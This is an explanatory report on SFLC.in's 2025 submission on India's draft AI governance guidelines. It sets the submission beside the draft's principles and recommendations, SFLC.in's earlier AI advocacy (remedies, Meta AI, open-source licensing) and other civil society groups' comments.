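# SFLC.in's submission on India's draft AI governance guidelines (2025)

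## The January 2025 draft report and the public consultation

On 27 February 2025 SFLC.in, the Software Freedom Law Center, India, published its recommendations on the government's January 2025 draft on how India should govern artificial intelligence. SFLC.in is a donor-supported legal services organisation that works on digital rights and free software. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) formed a new drafting committee in July 2025 and released the final India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the final guidelines as "a significantly changed revision" of the January draft.

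The government had taken inconsistent positions on regulating AI before the draft appeared. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems". In March 2024 the government issued an advisory, effective immediately, that told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism.

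According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, an advisory group with members from several ministries was assigned to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's senior adviser on science, chaired the group. A subcommittee under it wrote the draft. The Hindustan Times (2025) reported that MeitY formed the subcommittee on 9 November 2023, with Balaraman Ravindran, who heads data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, as its chair. (USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US-India business group, gives that date for the advisory group instead, but the other accounts agree that it was the subcommittee.) The Hindustan Times had reported on the draft's contents in October 2024, before its release.

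The "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development" is dated 6 January 2025. MeitY opened it for public comment the next day, with a deadline of 27 January. It later extended the deadline to 27 February, the day SFLC.in published its recommendations. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

### The eight principles

The subcommittee built largely on other people's lists. It drew on the AI principles of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, and treated earlier Indian work by the government think tank NITI Aayog and the software industry association NASSCOM as "a good baseline". Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, summarise the eight principles that resulted:

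- Transparency: users should have enough information to understand the AI system they are dealing with.
- Accountability: developers and deployers should take responsibility for how their systems work and what comes of them.
- Safety, reliability and robustness: systems should withstand errors and misuse, and somebody should monitor them regularly.
- Privacy and security: systems should comply with data protection law.
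- Fairness and non-discrimination: systems should include everyone and should not perpetuate prejudice.
- Human-centred values and "do no harm": humans should oversee AI systems, which should respect the rule of law.
- Inclusive and sustainable innovation: the benefits should reach everybody.
- Digital by design governance: the authorities should use digital technology to regulate AI and to secure compliance with the law.

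In its conclusion, the subcommittee referred to "the seven principles", although it had listed eight. This may be a slip, or a sign that the last one was added late. The eighth principle is for regulators, while the other seven concern AI systems and the people who make them.

The subcommittee set its own test above all of these. Regulation should exist to reduce harm, and since it "imposes costs on everyone", the risk of harm "has to be real and specific" before regulation is worth discussing, according to passages in Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. This is a high bar for new rules. But the subcommittee also counted lost innovation as a harm, reasoning that people may hold back where the law is unclear or has a gap. Under that definition, both tightening and loosening a rule can count as reducing harm, so the test is less decisive than it appears.

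*India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Sridhar, 2025) notes that the subcommittee preferred to start by regulating particular uses of AI, whoever carries them out, rather than by licensing the companies that build it. The subcommittee also declined to fix a rigid definition of AI.

### Three ideas for applying them

Applying such general principles requires working out when they apply and to whom. The subcommittee proposed looking at an AI system over its whole life, in stages it called development, deployment and diffusion. Development covers design, training and testing. Deployment means putting the system into use, and diffusion follows once people in many sectors rely on it. The risks differ from stage to stage. For example, a hiring tool might pass all its maker's tests but still do harm once most employers in a city use it, because the same applicants would be rejected everywhere.

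The subcommittee also wanted regulators to look at all the actors together. A summary on the legal site Mondaq lists the five kinds it named as data principals (the people whom data describes), data providers, AI developers, AI deployers and end users. Rules written for only one of these can miss harm that arises from their interactions. Looking at the whole chain could also help settle who is responsible for what, though the subcommittee did not settle this itself. Rautray (2025), in *AI Governance Guidelines*, complained that the draft left unclear how a data principal differs from a data provider or an end user, and what happens when the roles overlap.

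The draft's most distinctive idea is the techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design so that the technology helps enforce them. The subcommittee doubted that "command-and-control" regulation, in which an authority sets rules and polices them, could keep up with such a large and fast-moving field. It wanted to add "appropriate technology layers" to the law, along with human oversight. Fox Mandal's *Harm Mitigation as the Core Regulatory Principle for AI Governance* lists blockchain tracking, smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and programs that check compliance among the tools.

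*Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* (Dadhich, Piotti et al., 2025) reproduces the passage that explains the mechanism. The mechanism follows the model of the "consent artefact", part of an earlier MeitY framework for handling consent electronically. Every participant in the AI value chain (the developers, deployers and users of a system, and the data and computing power that pass between them) would receive a unique, unalterable identity. A record of their activities would link them into "liability chains". Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic app that one company built on a second company's model, and a third company supplied the training data. If the app misreads scans, the record would help to show where the fault arose, and the contracts between the companies would spread the cost. Each company would therefore have a reason to monitor its suppliers,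 and the subcommittee hoped this would lead to "successful self-regulation across the ecosystem".

It is far from obvious that this would work. Dadhich and colleagues, mostly legal academics, objected that consent artefacts were not designed to identify every player in a chain, so the only precedent offered fits poorly. Sridhar found a more basic ambiguity. "Techno-legal" could mean that companies must design their systems to comply with the law, or only that regulators should have better software. Only the first meaning would create new duties for companies, and the subcommittee did not say which it meant.

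### Gaps in existing law

The subcommittee reviewed existing law for gaps in its coverage of AI, and generally preferred to apply old statutes before writing new ones. It concluded that the Information Technology Act and the criminal code already allow the authorities to remove malicious deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and prosecute those who make them. But deepfakes have to be detected quickly, before they do damage, so the subcommittee suggested watermarks and fixed identifiers for the participants. On cybersecurity, it likewise found that India already has rules on reporting incidents and protecting critical infrastructure, a 2023 data protection statute and further requirements for particular sectors, and that their application to AI should be strengthened.

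On copyright, the subcommittee wrote that copying protected works into a training dataset without permission "can lead to infringement", and that the research exception in Indian law is "extremely narrow". According to a passage of the draft quoted by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, the exception covers only private or personal study without a view to gain, not commercial research or research by not-for-profit institutions. The subcommittee asked the public whether the law should allow training on bulk data without each owner's permission, and with what safeguards. It also asked who, if anyone, owns copyright in what a model produces. It left all of these questions open.

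The subcommittee asked whether current law can deal with bias, since people may not notice that a system has discriminated against them, and those who do may struggle to prove intent. It left other matters for later policy work, including competition law and "safe harbour", which protects internet intermediaries from liability for other people's content. The subcommittee observed that AI providers and deployers cannot count on that protection by default, because they often select or modify the content themselves. The Hindustan Times noted that this was a remark, not a recommendation.

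### The six recommendations

The subcommittee wanted MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser to set up a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or Governance Group. Its official members could come from ministries, standards bodies and regulators such as the central bank and the telecom authority, while other members could represent developers, deployers, data providers, data principals and end users. The committee would agree on a common roadmap, issue joint guidance and promote self-regulation. It would also try to learn about private AI systems whose makers do not currently deal with any regulator. The subcommittee called this an "empowered mechanism" but advised against giving the committee or its secretariat a statutory basis at this stage, because that would need more analysis. Without a statutory basis, the committee could coordinate regulators that have legal powers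 but would have no legal powers of its own over companies.

MeitY would house the Technical Secretariat, the committee's advisory and working arm. Its staff would include officials on loan from other departments, academics, consultants and recruits from outside government. The secretariat would map India's AI industry, assess risks and develop ways of measuring accountability. The proposal would bind nobody outside government, but three of the other recommendations depend on the secretariat to carry them out.

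One of these is the AI incident database, a proposed national record of harms that AI systems cause. The subcommittee defined incidents broadly, including malfunctions, discriminatory results, privacy violations, physical safety problems and unforeseen behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The secretariat would run the database, possibly with CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, keeping the records under its guidance. At first, reports would come from public bodies that deploy AI, while private companies would be encouraged to report voluntarily. The Hindustan Times wrote that public bodies would have to report "mandatorily", but Dadhich and colleagues give softer wording, that the database "should receive reports" from them, with no mention of a duty or a penalty. The subcommittee said the database "should not be started as an enforcement tool" and should focus on "harm mitigation,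 not fault finding". Unlawful conduct would remain subject to ordinary law.

The secretariat would also persuade industry to make voluntary commitments. The subcommittee envisaged transparency commitments for everyone and additional "baseline commitments" for highly capable or widely deployed systems. A company might disclose its system's purpose, publish regular transparency reports, test the quality of its data, let outside experts review its work, or have people attack its model to find weaknesses (red-teaming). The commitments could vary by sector. No law would enforce them, and the subcommittee set out no consequence for a company that signed but did not follow through.

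The draft report recommends only studying technical measures, and would not require developers to watermark anything. The secretariat would examine whether watermarks, labels and fact-checking tools suit the risks, especially deepfakes, and whether technology could track bad outcomes across sectors as they happen.

Only the last recommendation points towards binding law. A sub-group would work with MeitY on measures for the proposed Digital India Act, which is intended to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000. The measures would cover the legal framework, the capacity of regulators and the handling of grievances. However, the Act had not progressed since MeitY discussed it with stakeholders in the spring of 2023. The Centre for Internet & Society points out that the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said in January 2025 that there was no hurry about it.

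### Transparency, accountability, open source and rights

The draft addresses transparency through a principle, the voluntary commitments and a more tentative idea. The subcommittee thought "it might be useful to start examining a baseline framework" for transparency and responsibility across all sectors, since serious risks can also arise outside tightly regulated industries such as banking and health. This suggestion falls well short of a disclosure rule. The subcommittee also extended its thinking on transparency to government, using law enforcement as an example. It recognised the "black box" problem, in which even developers often cannot explain a model's output, but Rishikaa and Singh found no detail on what anyone should disclose to address it.

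The draft report makes developers and deployers accountable in principle. The Cell for Law and Technology at NLIU Bhopal observed in its *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the subcommittee called for "mechanisms" to clarify accountability without explaining how responsibility would be divided among the parties. The subcommittee did not propose an independent regulator, and in regulated sectors it wanted to first test how well existing liability rules apply to AI.

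None of the draft report's eight principles or six recommendations is about open-source AI, meaning AI whose components others may use, study, change and share. The report's list of actors puts model builders under "AI developers" whether they sell access to a model or give its weights away, so a volunteer project and a large company fall into the same category.

The draft report treats fundamental rights mainly as a limit on techno-legal tools. The subcommittee considered using these tools to trace "unlawful information" through developers and deployers after a valid government request, for purposes that included investigating crime. It acknowledged that such automated tools affect fundamental rights and wanted periodic reviews to check that they respect privacy and free speech. The report also addresses rights through its principles on privacy, fairness and human-centred values, though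 the subcommittee limited its concern about bias to what is "legally or socially prohibited". The recommendations give people harmed by AI systems no new right to an explanation or compensation, though the subcommittee hoped for better grievance procedures under the Digital India Act.

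## What SFLC.in told the ministry

SFLC.in, active since 2010, is a registered society of lawyers, policy analysts, students and technologists who give free legal advice, help programmers release free software (software that anyone may run, study, change and share) and comment on draft laws. It also tracks internet shutdowns and political parties' use of AI. Its posts on AI go back to June 2018, when it wrote about an early government policy proposal.

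In the short introduction to its submission of 27 February 2025, SFLC.in recognised the government's efforts "to build discourse and invite comments" and went on to make recommendations. A search found neither the recommendations nor press coverage quoting them. Little can be inferred from the friendly opening, since SFLC.in had greeted an earlier government paper on facial recognition in much the same way. Its other statements on AI, from 2020 to 2026, record what it wanted at various times, but the submission may have repeated those positions, dropped them or gone well beyond them.

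### Remedies and proper consultation

In July 2020 NITI Aayog circulated a working document on "Responsible #AIForAll" and gave the public until 10 August to comment. SFLC.in asked for more time, citing a government policy that calls for 30 days of consultation on new laws and policies, and NITI Aayog later moved the deadline to 28 August. MeitY's original comment period for the January 2025 draft was 20 days, shorter than the policy calls for, but the extension brought it to 51.

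SFLC.in also wanted to know who had helped write the document. According to its *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI*, it requested details of the expert consultation on 5 August under India's right to information law. In its comments on the document, it complained that NITI Aayog had not published the list of experts.

SFLC.in's main complaint was that NITI Aayog had set out no road map for legislation and had not explained what citizens could do after an AI system harmed them. It wanted a legislative framework that set out citizens' rights, remedies and a way to bring grievances. It also faulted the document for ignoring useful applications of AI, such as better public services, accessibility for disabled people and disease control.

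A principle of fairness does little for someone whose loan application a bank's model wrongly rejects if they cannot find out why or get the decision corrected. NITI Aayog could fairly have replied that it was a think tank writing about ethics and had no power to create remedies, but people would still have needed them. The draft report's recommendations did not fill this gap, which SFLC.in had identified more than four years earlier.

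NITI Aayog returned to the subject in November 2022 with a discussion paper on facial recognition. SFLC.in welcomed the paper in the introduction to its comments and hoped for further research on how the principles of responsible AI apply to different types of system. SFLC.in is much blunter on its AI project page, where it objects to the "flagrant use" of facial recognition in various Indian states. It is presumably objecting mainly to use by government, which voluntary commitments by companies would do little to restrain.

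### The letter about Meta AI

SFLC.in made its most forceful request to MeitY on 9 July 2024, when it wrote to the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asking the ministry to stop the rollout of Meta AI in India "forthwith". Meta had just added the assistant, built on its Llama 3 model, to WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Messenger there. The request followed joint letters in March to the Election Commission and platform companies about generative AI and manipulated media.

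SFLC.in began with Meta's plan to train the assistant on public posts by users and non-users. It wrote that EU law requires platforms to let people opt out of such processing, but that Indian law had no similar requirement and the country's 2023 data protection statute was not yet in force. Complainants had challenged Meta's plans in 11 European countries, the Irish regulator had stalled the rollout, and Brazil's regulator had suspended the privacy policy that allowed the training. SFLC.in concluded that AI systems should not process people's data "en masse in the absence of regulation". It asked for a simple way to opt out because it found the existing process "long-winded and obfuscating". It also called transparency and accountability the "cornerstones of any ethical AI framework" and cited the Supreme Court's 2017 Puttaswamy judgment, which recognised privacy as a fundamental right.

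Meta's best defence, that the posts were already public and a clumsy opt-out existed, works better for its users than for other people. SFLC.in's *Meta AI Rollout Raises Privacy Concerns* includes remarks that SFLC.in's legal director, Prasanth Sugathan, made to the news site News18. He gave the example of a friend who appears in a user's photograph but has no account with Meta. That friend never agreed to anything and may not know that there is anything to refuse. Even a very good opt-out would not solve this, so the example supports limiting what Meta may collect.

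SFLC.in's case for its remedy was weaker. It named no statute under which the ministry could halt a product, and it had itself pointed out that the relevant law did not yet apply. A ministerial order would have resembled the short-lived advisory of March 2024. The remedy is also in some tension with SFLC.in's worries about official power over the internet. It raised those worries again in 2026 when, as Tech Observer reported, it urged MeitY to withdraw draft rules that it thought would expand government control over speech. The two positions are compatible if a statute sets limits for both companies and officials, but India had no such statute in operation in July 2024.

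### Regulation as a necessity

SFLC.in held a public discussion in Delhi on 25 November 2024, about six weeks before the date on the draft report. Its founder, Mishi Choudhary, said there that India needed regulation, whether a risk-based approach like the EU's or its own framework. SFLC.in summarised her as saying that "functioning without one is not an option". The Quint's *SFLC.IN Hosts Dialogue on AI* quotes Choudhary calling for "proactive and pro-innovation regulations", though not at the expense of human rights, equity or the environment.

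This is hard to reconcile with the draft report's "real and specific" test for harm. Choudhary wanted to move away from "reactive measures", and a rule that waits for specific harm is reactive almost by definition. The subcommittee would answer that rules written too early are often wrong and that small companies feel the cost most. Choudhary's remarks do not answer that objection in any detail, because they do not specify which uses of AI the law should cover or what it should require. Official opinion has since moved towards Choudhary's view that India needs a law. According to *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026), the government was saying by September 2026 that the country may need a dedicated AI statute.

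### What counts as open-source AI

The second panel in Delhi discussed "How Open is Open-Source AI?" The answer is fairly settled for ordinary software, because programmers work in source code, and a licence that lets everyone use, study, change and share that code covers nearly everything that matters. An AI model consists of the code that trains and runs it, the data it learned from, and the weights, which are the numbers from training that determine how the model responds. A developer can release some of these and withhold the rest. For example, a company that downloads only the weights of a Telugu speech model can run it and adapt it for a call centre, but cannot check which dialects the model learned from or whether the speakers agreed to the recordings.

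The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. According to *Can Open-Source AI Models Be Trusted?* (Mahadik, 2024), an Indian Express report on the panel, Meta's Llama does not meet the definition because Meta does not provide the training data and restricts commercial use by companies with very large numbers of users.

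The licence restriction is enough on its own, since it plainly conflicts with use for any purpose. The point about data is less clear, because the OSI asks developers for detailed information about their training data but lets them keep the data itself closed. Some supporters of openness think this is too lenient. A blogger at Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, writes in *On the OSAID Definition*, "I don't trust research that doesn't publish its data". So a model could meet the OSI's definition and still seem closed to many people.

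Some developers do release nearly everything. A speaker from the research group EleutherAI said at a panel that its Pythia model fits the OSI definition and that others can reproduce it in full, according to the *SXSW Retrospective* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Meta's side defended custom licences and acceptable use policies as a way to reduce misuse of general-purpose models. That is a reasonable case for banning particular uses, but it does not explain restrictions based on a company's number of users, which look more like protection against large competitors.

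Calling a restricted model open is known as "openwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A developer that does this may get the goodwill that goes with openness, and perhaps lighter legal treatment, while keeping control of the parts that matter. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source models from certain duties. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told the Delhi audience that clear definitions and safeguards were needed to prevent openwashing. Sunil Abraham, Meta's policy director in India, agreed that a consensus on the definition becomes necessary "if your regulatory obligations are going to change", then asked what should happen to a model that meets 98 per cent of the definition.

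In India, the incentive to use the label "open" loosely is mostly commercial, since the draft report offered open-source developers no special treatment. OpenUK's *India AI Openness Report August 2025* (2025) cites a study by the National Law School of India University, which found that Indian organisations strongly prefer free and open-source software, mainly because it saves money, can be customised and builds their own technical skills. A buyer with those aims might be content with free model weights, but one that wanted to audit a model for bias would need much more, and could not tell from the label alone whether the model provided it.

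BMZ Digital's *Policy Brief on Open source AI in India* (2026) partly answers Abraham's question by treating openness as a matter of degree. It matches the components a developer releases with the results they make possible, such as transparency, affordability, customisation and accountability. A legislator who wants to exempt open models from a duty would still have to decide which models qualify, but could base that decision on the purpose of the duty. For instance, a developer might have to disclose its data sources to be exempt from a transparency rule, whether or not it released the weights.

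SFLC.in strongly favours openness but has been less definite about what counts as open. On its project page, it advocates "open systems in AI" that everyone can access and learn from, regardless of status or money. In 2025, two of its staff proposed a talk based on interviews for a forthcoming white paper, *Harnessing Open-Source in AI*, but FOSS United, an Indian free software group, rejected the proposal. In it, the staff called openness in AI "fluid and vulnerable to 'open-washing'". They reported that some interviewees would settle for published weights while others wanted full transparency about training data, but they did not choose between the two positions.

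### Whether openness makes a model trustworthy

The panellists in Delhi disagreed about how much openness achieves, and their views are not SFLC.in's. Tiwari warned that users can simply remove many of an open model's safeguards, and named child sexual abuse material as one of the resulting dangers. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. But Tiwari objected to treating open models as risky and closed models as safe. Closed models also cause harm, and outsiders have fewer ways to investigate it.

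Abraham doubted that openness would help explain hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. Abraham argued that anyone can spot a back door in published source code, but no theory explains why a language model gives a particular answer, which also depends partly on the user's prompt. Abraham also thought it "almost impossible" for a developer to hide something from the user. This conflicts with the argument that models are black boxes, because if nobody can read the weights, hiding something in them should be easier than hiding it in code.

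Chaitanya Chokkareddy, chief technology officer of the Indian company Ozonetel, thought the remedy lay in the training data, and said that a model never trained on nude photographs cannot generate one. This is too strong as a general rule, because models can combine elements of their training data in new ways. But it is a good argument for publishing the data, or at least a full description of it, because outsiders otherwise cannot check what a developer left out.

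Copyright is an obstacle to disclosing training data. Tiwari pointed out that companies which list their training datasets "will be taken to court" by authors, publishers and newspapers. The subcommittee's reading of Indian copyright law makes that fear realistic. A strict disclosure rule would therefore expose developers, especially the most open ones, to lawsuits unless Parliament also settled when they may train on protected works.

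### Public money and shared data

SFLC.in took up these questions at a consultation in Hyderabad on 31 January 2026, which it held with VISWAM.ai, FOSS United and the Linux Foundation ahead of the India AI Impact Summit. SFLC.in's *Understanding Trust and Safety in AI* summarises two closed-door roundtables. At one, participants discussed the principle of "public money, public good" and whether developers who take state funding should have to release their models' weights and explain their methods. They also considered public audits to check whether models serve poor and remote communities. Three SFLC.in staff took part, but the summary does not present these ideas as the organisation's demands.

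A funding condition would be easier to introduce than a general law. The government could write it into grants and contracts, and anyone who objected could decline the money. But it would not apply to the largest private models, and publishing the weights of some publicly funded systems, such as fraud detectors, could help people evade them.

The other roundtable discussed a working paper on generative AI and copyright from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. Speakers largely opposed the paper's proposed "hybrid model" because it would not let copyright owners opt in or out of AI training. They also feared that payments would be too small and hard for many people to obtain. Their complaint resembles SFLC.in's objection to Meta AI, which concerned social media users rather than authors.

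SFLC.in did release a draft licence for datasets under its own name, jointly with VISWAM.ai, for comment. Chokkareddy had said in Delhi that he and SFLC.in had spent six months looking for a licence that would keep a Telugu speech dataset, and any models built on it, open. The draft borrows from copyleft, the free software rule that anyone who passes on a modified program must do so on the same terms. Users of a dataset would have to credit its provider, claim no proprietary rights over it, contribute their changes to the community and release any modified dataset under the same licence. Sugathan said the purpose was to stop big technology companies from appropriating a community's work "without even attributing them".

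The licence would bind those who accept it, which makes it stronger than a voluntary code, but its force depends on the copyright question that the subcommittee left open. A copyleft licence works because copying would otherwise be unlawful. If India allowed companies to train on any data without permission, they could ignore the licence. The duty to share "modifications or derivations" also clearly covers a corrected set of recordings, but it may not cover a speech model trained on them, which a large company would most want to keep to itself.

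## What other civil society groups said about the same draft

Five other groups published their comments on the draft report, in full or in summary. Four wanted the government to do more to protect people's rights. The fifth, the Internet Governance Project, thought the subcommittee was already too ready to treat AI as needing its own rules.

### The five responses

Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025), in *The Centre for Internet and Society’s comments and recommendations*, asked the subcommittee to set out the scope of the term "AI" at the start, though they did not insist on a definition. They also asked it to justify dividing a system's life into development, deployment and diffusion, a sequence they had not seen in any major publication. The OECD, for example, has a separate phase for verification and validation, while the subcommittee included testing in development. They worried most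 that "digital by design" governance could exclude many people in India, where literacy and internet access are lower than in OECD countries. They cited a land records programme in Andhra Pradesh that used blockchain with some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital rights organisation, wanted legislation to require external audits and assessments of how algorithms affect people. It argued that principles such as fairness remain aspirations unless they can be enforced. It wanted the law to regulate high-risk systems, such as those used in policing or welfare distribution, more strictly than simple chatbots, much as the EU's AI Act does. It also objected that MeitY had accepted comments only in English and only through an online form.

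IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on technology and social justice, asked for a human rights approach to the development, deployment and use of AI. On deepfakes, it cited an article of the EU's AI Act that requires anyone who deploys a system that generates them to disclose that the content is artificial. It wanted developers and deployers to reduce bias by training on good-quality data, and to regularly evaluate how their systems affect fundamental rights.

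Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, recommended that the government be required to make disclosures about its own AI systems. It also wanted the transparency principle to cover the nature and type of training data. It asked that traceability not apply to end-to-end encrypted platforms, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. To trace a deepfake, the operator of such a platform would have to give every user an identifier and track chains of messages, which would mean rebuilding the service without the privacy people use it for. Access Now suggested better reporting tools and ways for users to check where a file came from.

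The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States, called AI "a marketing term" for many different computing applications and saw no need for entirely new ways of governing them. It doubted that watermarks, platform labels and fact-checking tools would do enough about bias, misuse and gaps in accountability. The doubt is sound, since a watermark can show that a picture came from an image generator but cannot show whether a bank's model treats women fairly. It is slightly unfair to the subcommittee, however, which had only proposed to study such tools. The project also advised MeitY to use existing global databases of AI incidents instead of creating another.

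### How MeitY ran the consultation

SpicyIP's *Comments Invited on “AI Governance and Guidelines Development” Report (February 27)* (2025) directed readers to the form through which the ministry collected comments. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that collecting comments this way shut out marginalised communities, smaller businesses and people who do not speak English. It asked for documents in several languages, public hearings, the publication of every submission and a chance to respond to other people's comments. The longer deadline addressed its complaint about time but not the language barrier.

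It is also unclear how many people took part. Storyboard18 reported that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told Parliament on 19 March 2025, three weeks after the deadline, that "more than 100 suggestions" had come in. The later figure was far higher, at more than 2,500. Perhaps one figure is for organisations and the other is for separate comments on parts of the draft, but neither the minister nor the drafting committee explained the difference. The committee said in the Guidelines that the submissions came from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. It did not list civil society organisations, though it may have counted them as think tanks.

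Some groups also commented on who should be involved at later stages. Access Now wanted academics, researchers and civil society to advise the proposed inter-ministerial committee, and wanted industry groups to consult outsiders before drafting their voluntary commitments. The Centre for Internet and Society worried that experts on loan from industry might dominate the Technical Secretariat. It suggested a cap on their share of the seats, full disclosure of every expert's affiliations, and places for civil society.

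### Where the groups agreed and disagreed

The groups agreed most about the limits of using technology to regulate. The Centre for Internet and Society wanted the government to map existing central and state laws, and check whether regulators could enforce them, before it adopted a techno-legal approach everywhere. The Internet Governance Project also preferred to apply existing law. The Internet Freedom Foundation shared the Centre's fear that automated government services would exclude people with little digital access.

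The groups that commented on the AI incident database wanted different things from it. IT for Change wanted reporting of serious incidents to be mandatory. Access Now wanted the public to know about the database and be able to scrutinise it. The Centre for Internet and Society wanted researchers and civil society to have access. It also wanted risk assessments before deployment, because a database records harm only after it has happened. The subcommittee expected public bodies to supply the first reports, but the Centre doubted that they would always understand systems they had bought from others.

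The groups disagreed more sharply about whether the law should impose new obligations. The Internet Freedom Foundation went furthest, wanting a statute with audits and oversight. IT for Change asked for baseline commitments from all AI systems, whereas the subcommittee had reserved these for highly capable or widely deployed ones. Access Now wanted binding rules for government bodies but accepted voluntary commitments from companies. The Centre for Internet and Society recommended audits without saying that the law should require them.

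The Internet Governance Project thought that companies would, and should, settle many questions of liability by contract. This works reasonably well between a hospital and the company that sells it a diagnostic tool, but badly for the patient, who signed no contract with the developer and had no say in how they divided the risk. The group accepted stronger state intervention for high-risk uses, and suggested that medical AI might need the kind of review that prescription drugs get. Like the Internet Freedom Foundation, it would regulate a diagnostic system more strictly than a chatbot, but it would rely on the rules for medicine, while the Foundation would rely on a law about AI.

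The Internet Governance Project argued that discrimination by gender is already illegal in India, so anyone who can prove that an AI application discriminates can challenge it under existing law. The Internet Freedom Foundation was concerned about "proxy discrimination", in which a system relies on data that stands in for caste or religion. For example, a lender's model might have no data on applicants' caste and still reject most people from certain neighbourhoods. To prove discrimination, the applicants would need to know the model's decisions about thousands of other people. Existing law may well forbid the result, but it is difficult to use without audits or disclosure.

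### The case for voluntary measures

Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer who previously led public policy for Google in India, made a much fuller case for self-regulation in *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, which the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras published in April 2025. He drew on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts and disclosed that he consults for organisations that could benefit from his findings.

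Mohanty uses "self-regulation" to mean principles, commitments and standards that companies adopt voluntarily and courts cannot enforce. He argues that companies know their own systems best and can change a code faster than a legislature can change a statute. He also argues that voluntary codes would let regulators with few staff concentrate on the most dangerous uses, and would produce evidence about what companies do, which the government could use if it wrote binding rules later. This evidence matters because India has little data on harm from AI, so a law written now would rest partly on guesses.

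He does not think that companies will behave well merely because the government asks them to. His conditions are fairly demanding:

- The government should classify uses of AI by risk, with evidence of harm from India, to decide where voluntary measures are suitable.
- It should start the process, help to draft the codes, settle disputes between companies and endorse the result.
- Companies should gain something by joining, such as public contracts, grants or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision.
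- Companies should face pressure from transparency reports, outside certification, monitoring by competitors and civil society, and questions from parliamentary committees.
- Public institutions, including an AI Safety Institute, should have the expertise to set benchmarks and compare what companies report.

Mohanty also expects that some dangers, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, will need binding rules. He thinks "superintelligence" may not need regulation yet, because there is no tangible evidence of harm.

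His definition and his conditions conflict somewhat. A code is supposed to be free of compulsion, but a company that depends on government contracts could hardly refuse one that the government made a condition of bidding. He also describes self-regulation both as a complete approach and as a step towards a fuller framework. Neither point defeats his argument, but they do suggest that self-regulation works best when it is not entirely voluntary, which is close to what its critics say.

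Mohanty reports those critics fairly. Many people in civil society told him that self-regulation serves companies' interests and is unlikely to change harmful behaviour, although it could be useful alongside binding rules. Industry usually took a fairly similar position, favouring voluntary measures first and then specific rules for high-risk uses. They disagreed mainly about timing and the burden of proof. Companies want evidence that self-regulation has failed before the government steps in, while the Internet Freedom Foundation wants legal duties in place before a risky system goes into use.

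The Centre for Internet and Society reported results from a survey on AI in healthcare, conducted between January and April 2024. It found that 77 per cent of the healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of the technology companies audited or evaluated their privacy and security measures for data. It is encouraging that most did some checking, but over a third of the technology companies did not report doing so, even though the data is about people's illnesses. The question also did not cover whether the systems were accurate or fair, and the answers were self-reported.

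Better incentives would not fix another weakness of voluntary measures, which is that a company's reputation suffers only if the public finds out what went wrong. Some of the executives Mohanty describes were reluctant to disclose much, citing trade secrets and security. IT for Change wanted intellectual property law revised so that companies could not misuse trade secrets to avoid accountability. A legal duty to report serious incidents would help even a mostly voluntary system, because customers, competitors and journalists could respond to what companies reported.

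Market incentives also do little to constrain the state. A police force does not lose customers when its facial recognition system misidentifies someone, and it does not bid for public contracts. The Internet Freedom Foundation later wrote, in an article The Wire republished as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, that it had wanted government use of AI held to the highest constitutional standard. Access Now's request for mandatory government disclosure is more modest and easier to carry out, and Mohanty's case for industry self-regulation is not an argument against it.

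### Open source and copyright

The full responses from the Centre for Internet and Society, Access Now and the Internet Governance Project do not mention open source, nor do the summaries by the Internet Freedom Foundation and IT for Change. The closest point is IT for Change's request for a public repository of algorithms, which could show people which systems exist and what they do without giving anyone the right to reuse them. In these texts, none of the groups objects that the draft put volunteer projects and large companies in the same category.

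Copyright got more attention. The Centre for Internet and Society called it premature to presume that training on protected works is infringement, because a model does not use a work for its expression in the way a reader does. It suggested exceptions that vary by type of work and public-interest purpose. IT for Change was willing to consider "fair learning", but also wanted communities to share in the value created by AI trained on public datasets. The Internet Governance Project saw licences for training data as proof that private parties can settle these issues themselves.

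### Who can claim credit for a change

The deadline extension shows how hard it is to credit a change to one group. The Internet Freedom Foundation said that MeitY acted after the Foundation and other organisations urged it to. Nagar (2025), in *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*, attributed the decision to requests from stakeholders in general. Both accounts are probably right, but neither shows that any single request was decisive.

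It is even harder to tell who influenced the content of the policy. The drafting committee later recommended that organisations deploying AI set up ways for people to report harm and seek redress. The Centre for Internet and Society and the Internet Freedom Foundation had both asked for means of redress. SFLC.in had made a similar request of NITI Aayog in 2020, and the subcommittee itself had hoped for better grievance procedures. Any of them might have influenced the committee, or it might have reached the same conclusion alone. In the article that The Wire republished, the Internet Freedom Foundation was careful to credit some of the ideas in the Guidelines to itself "and other civil society organisations".

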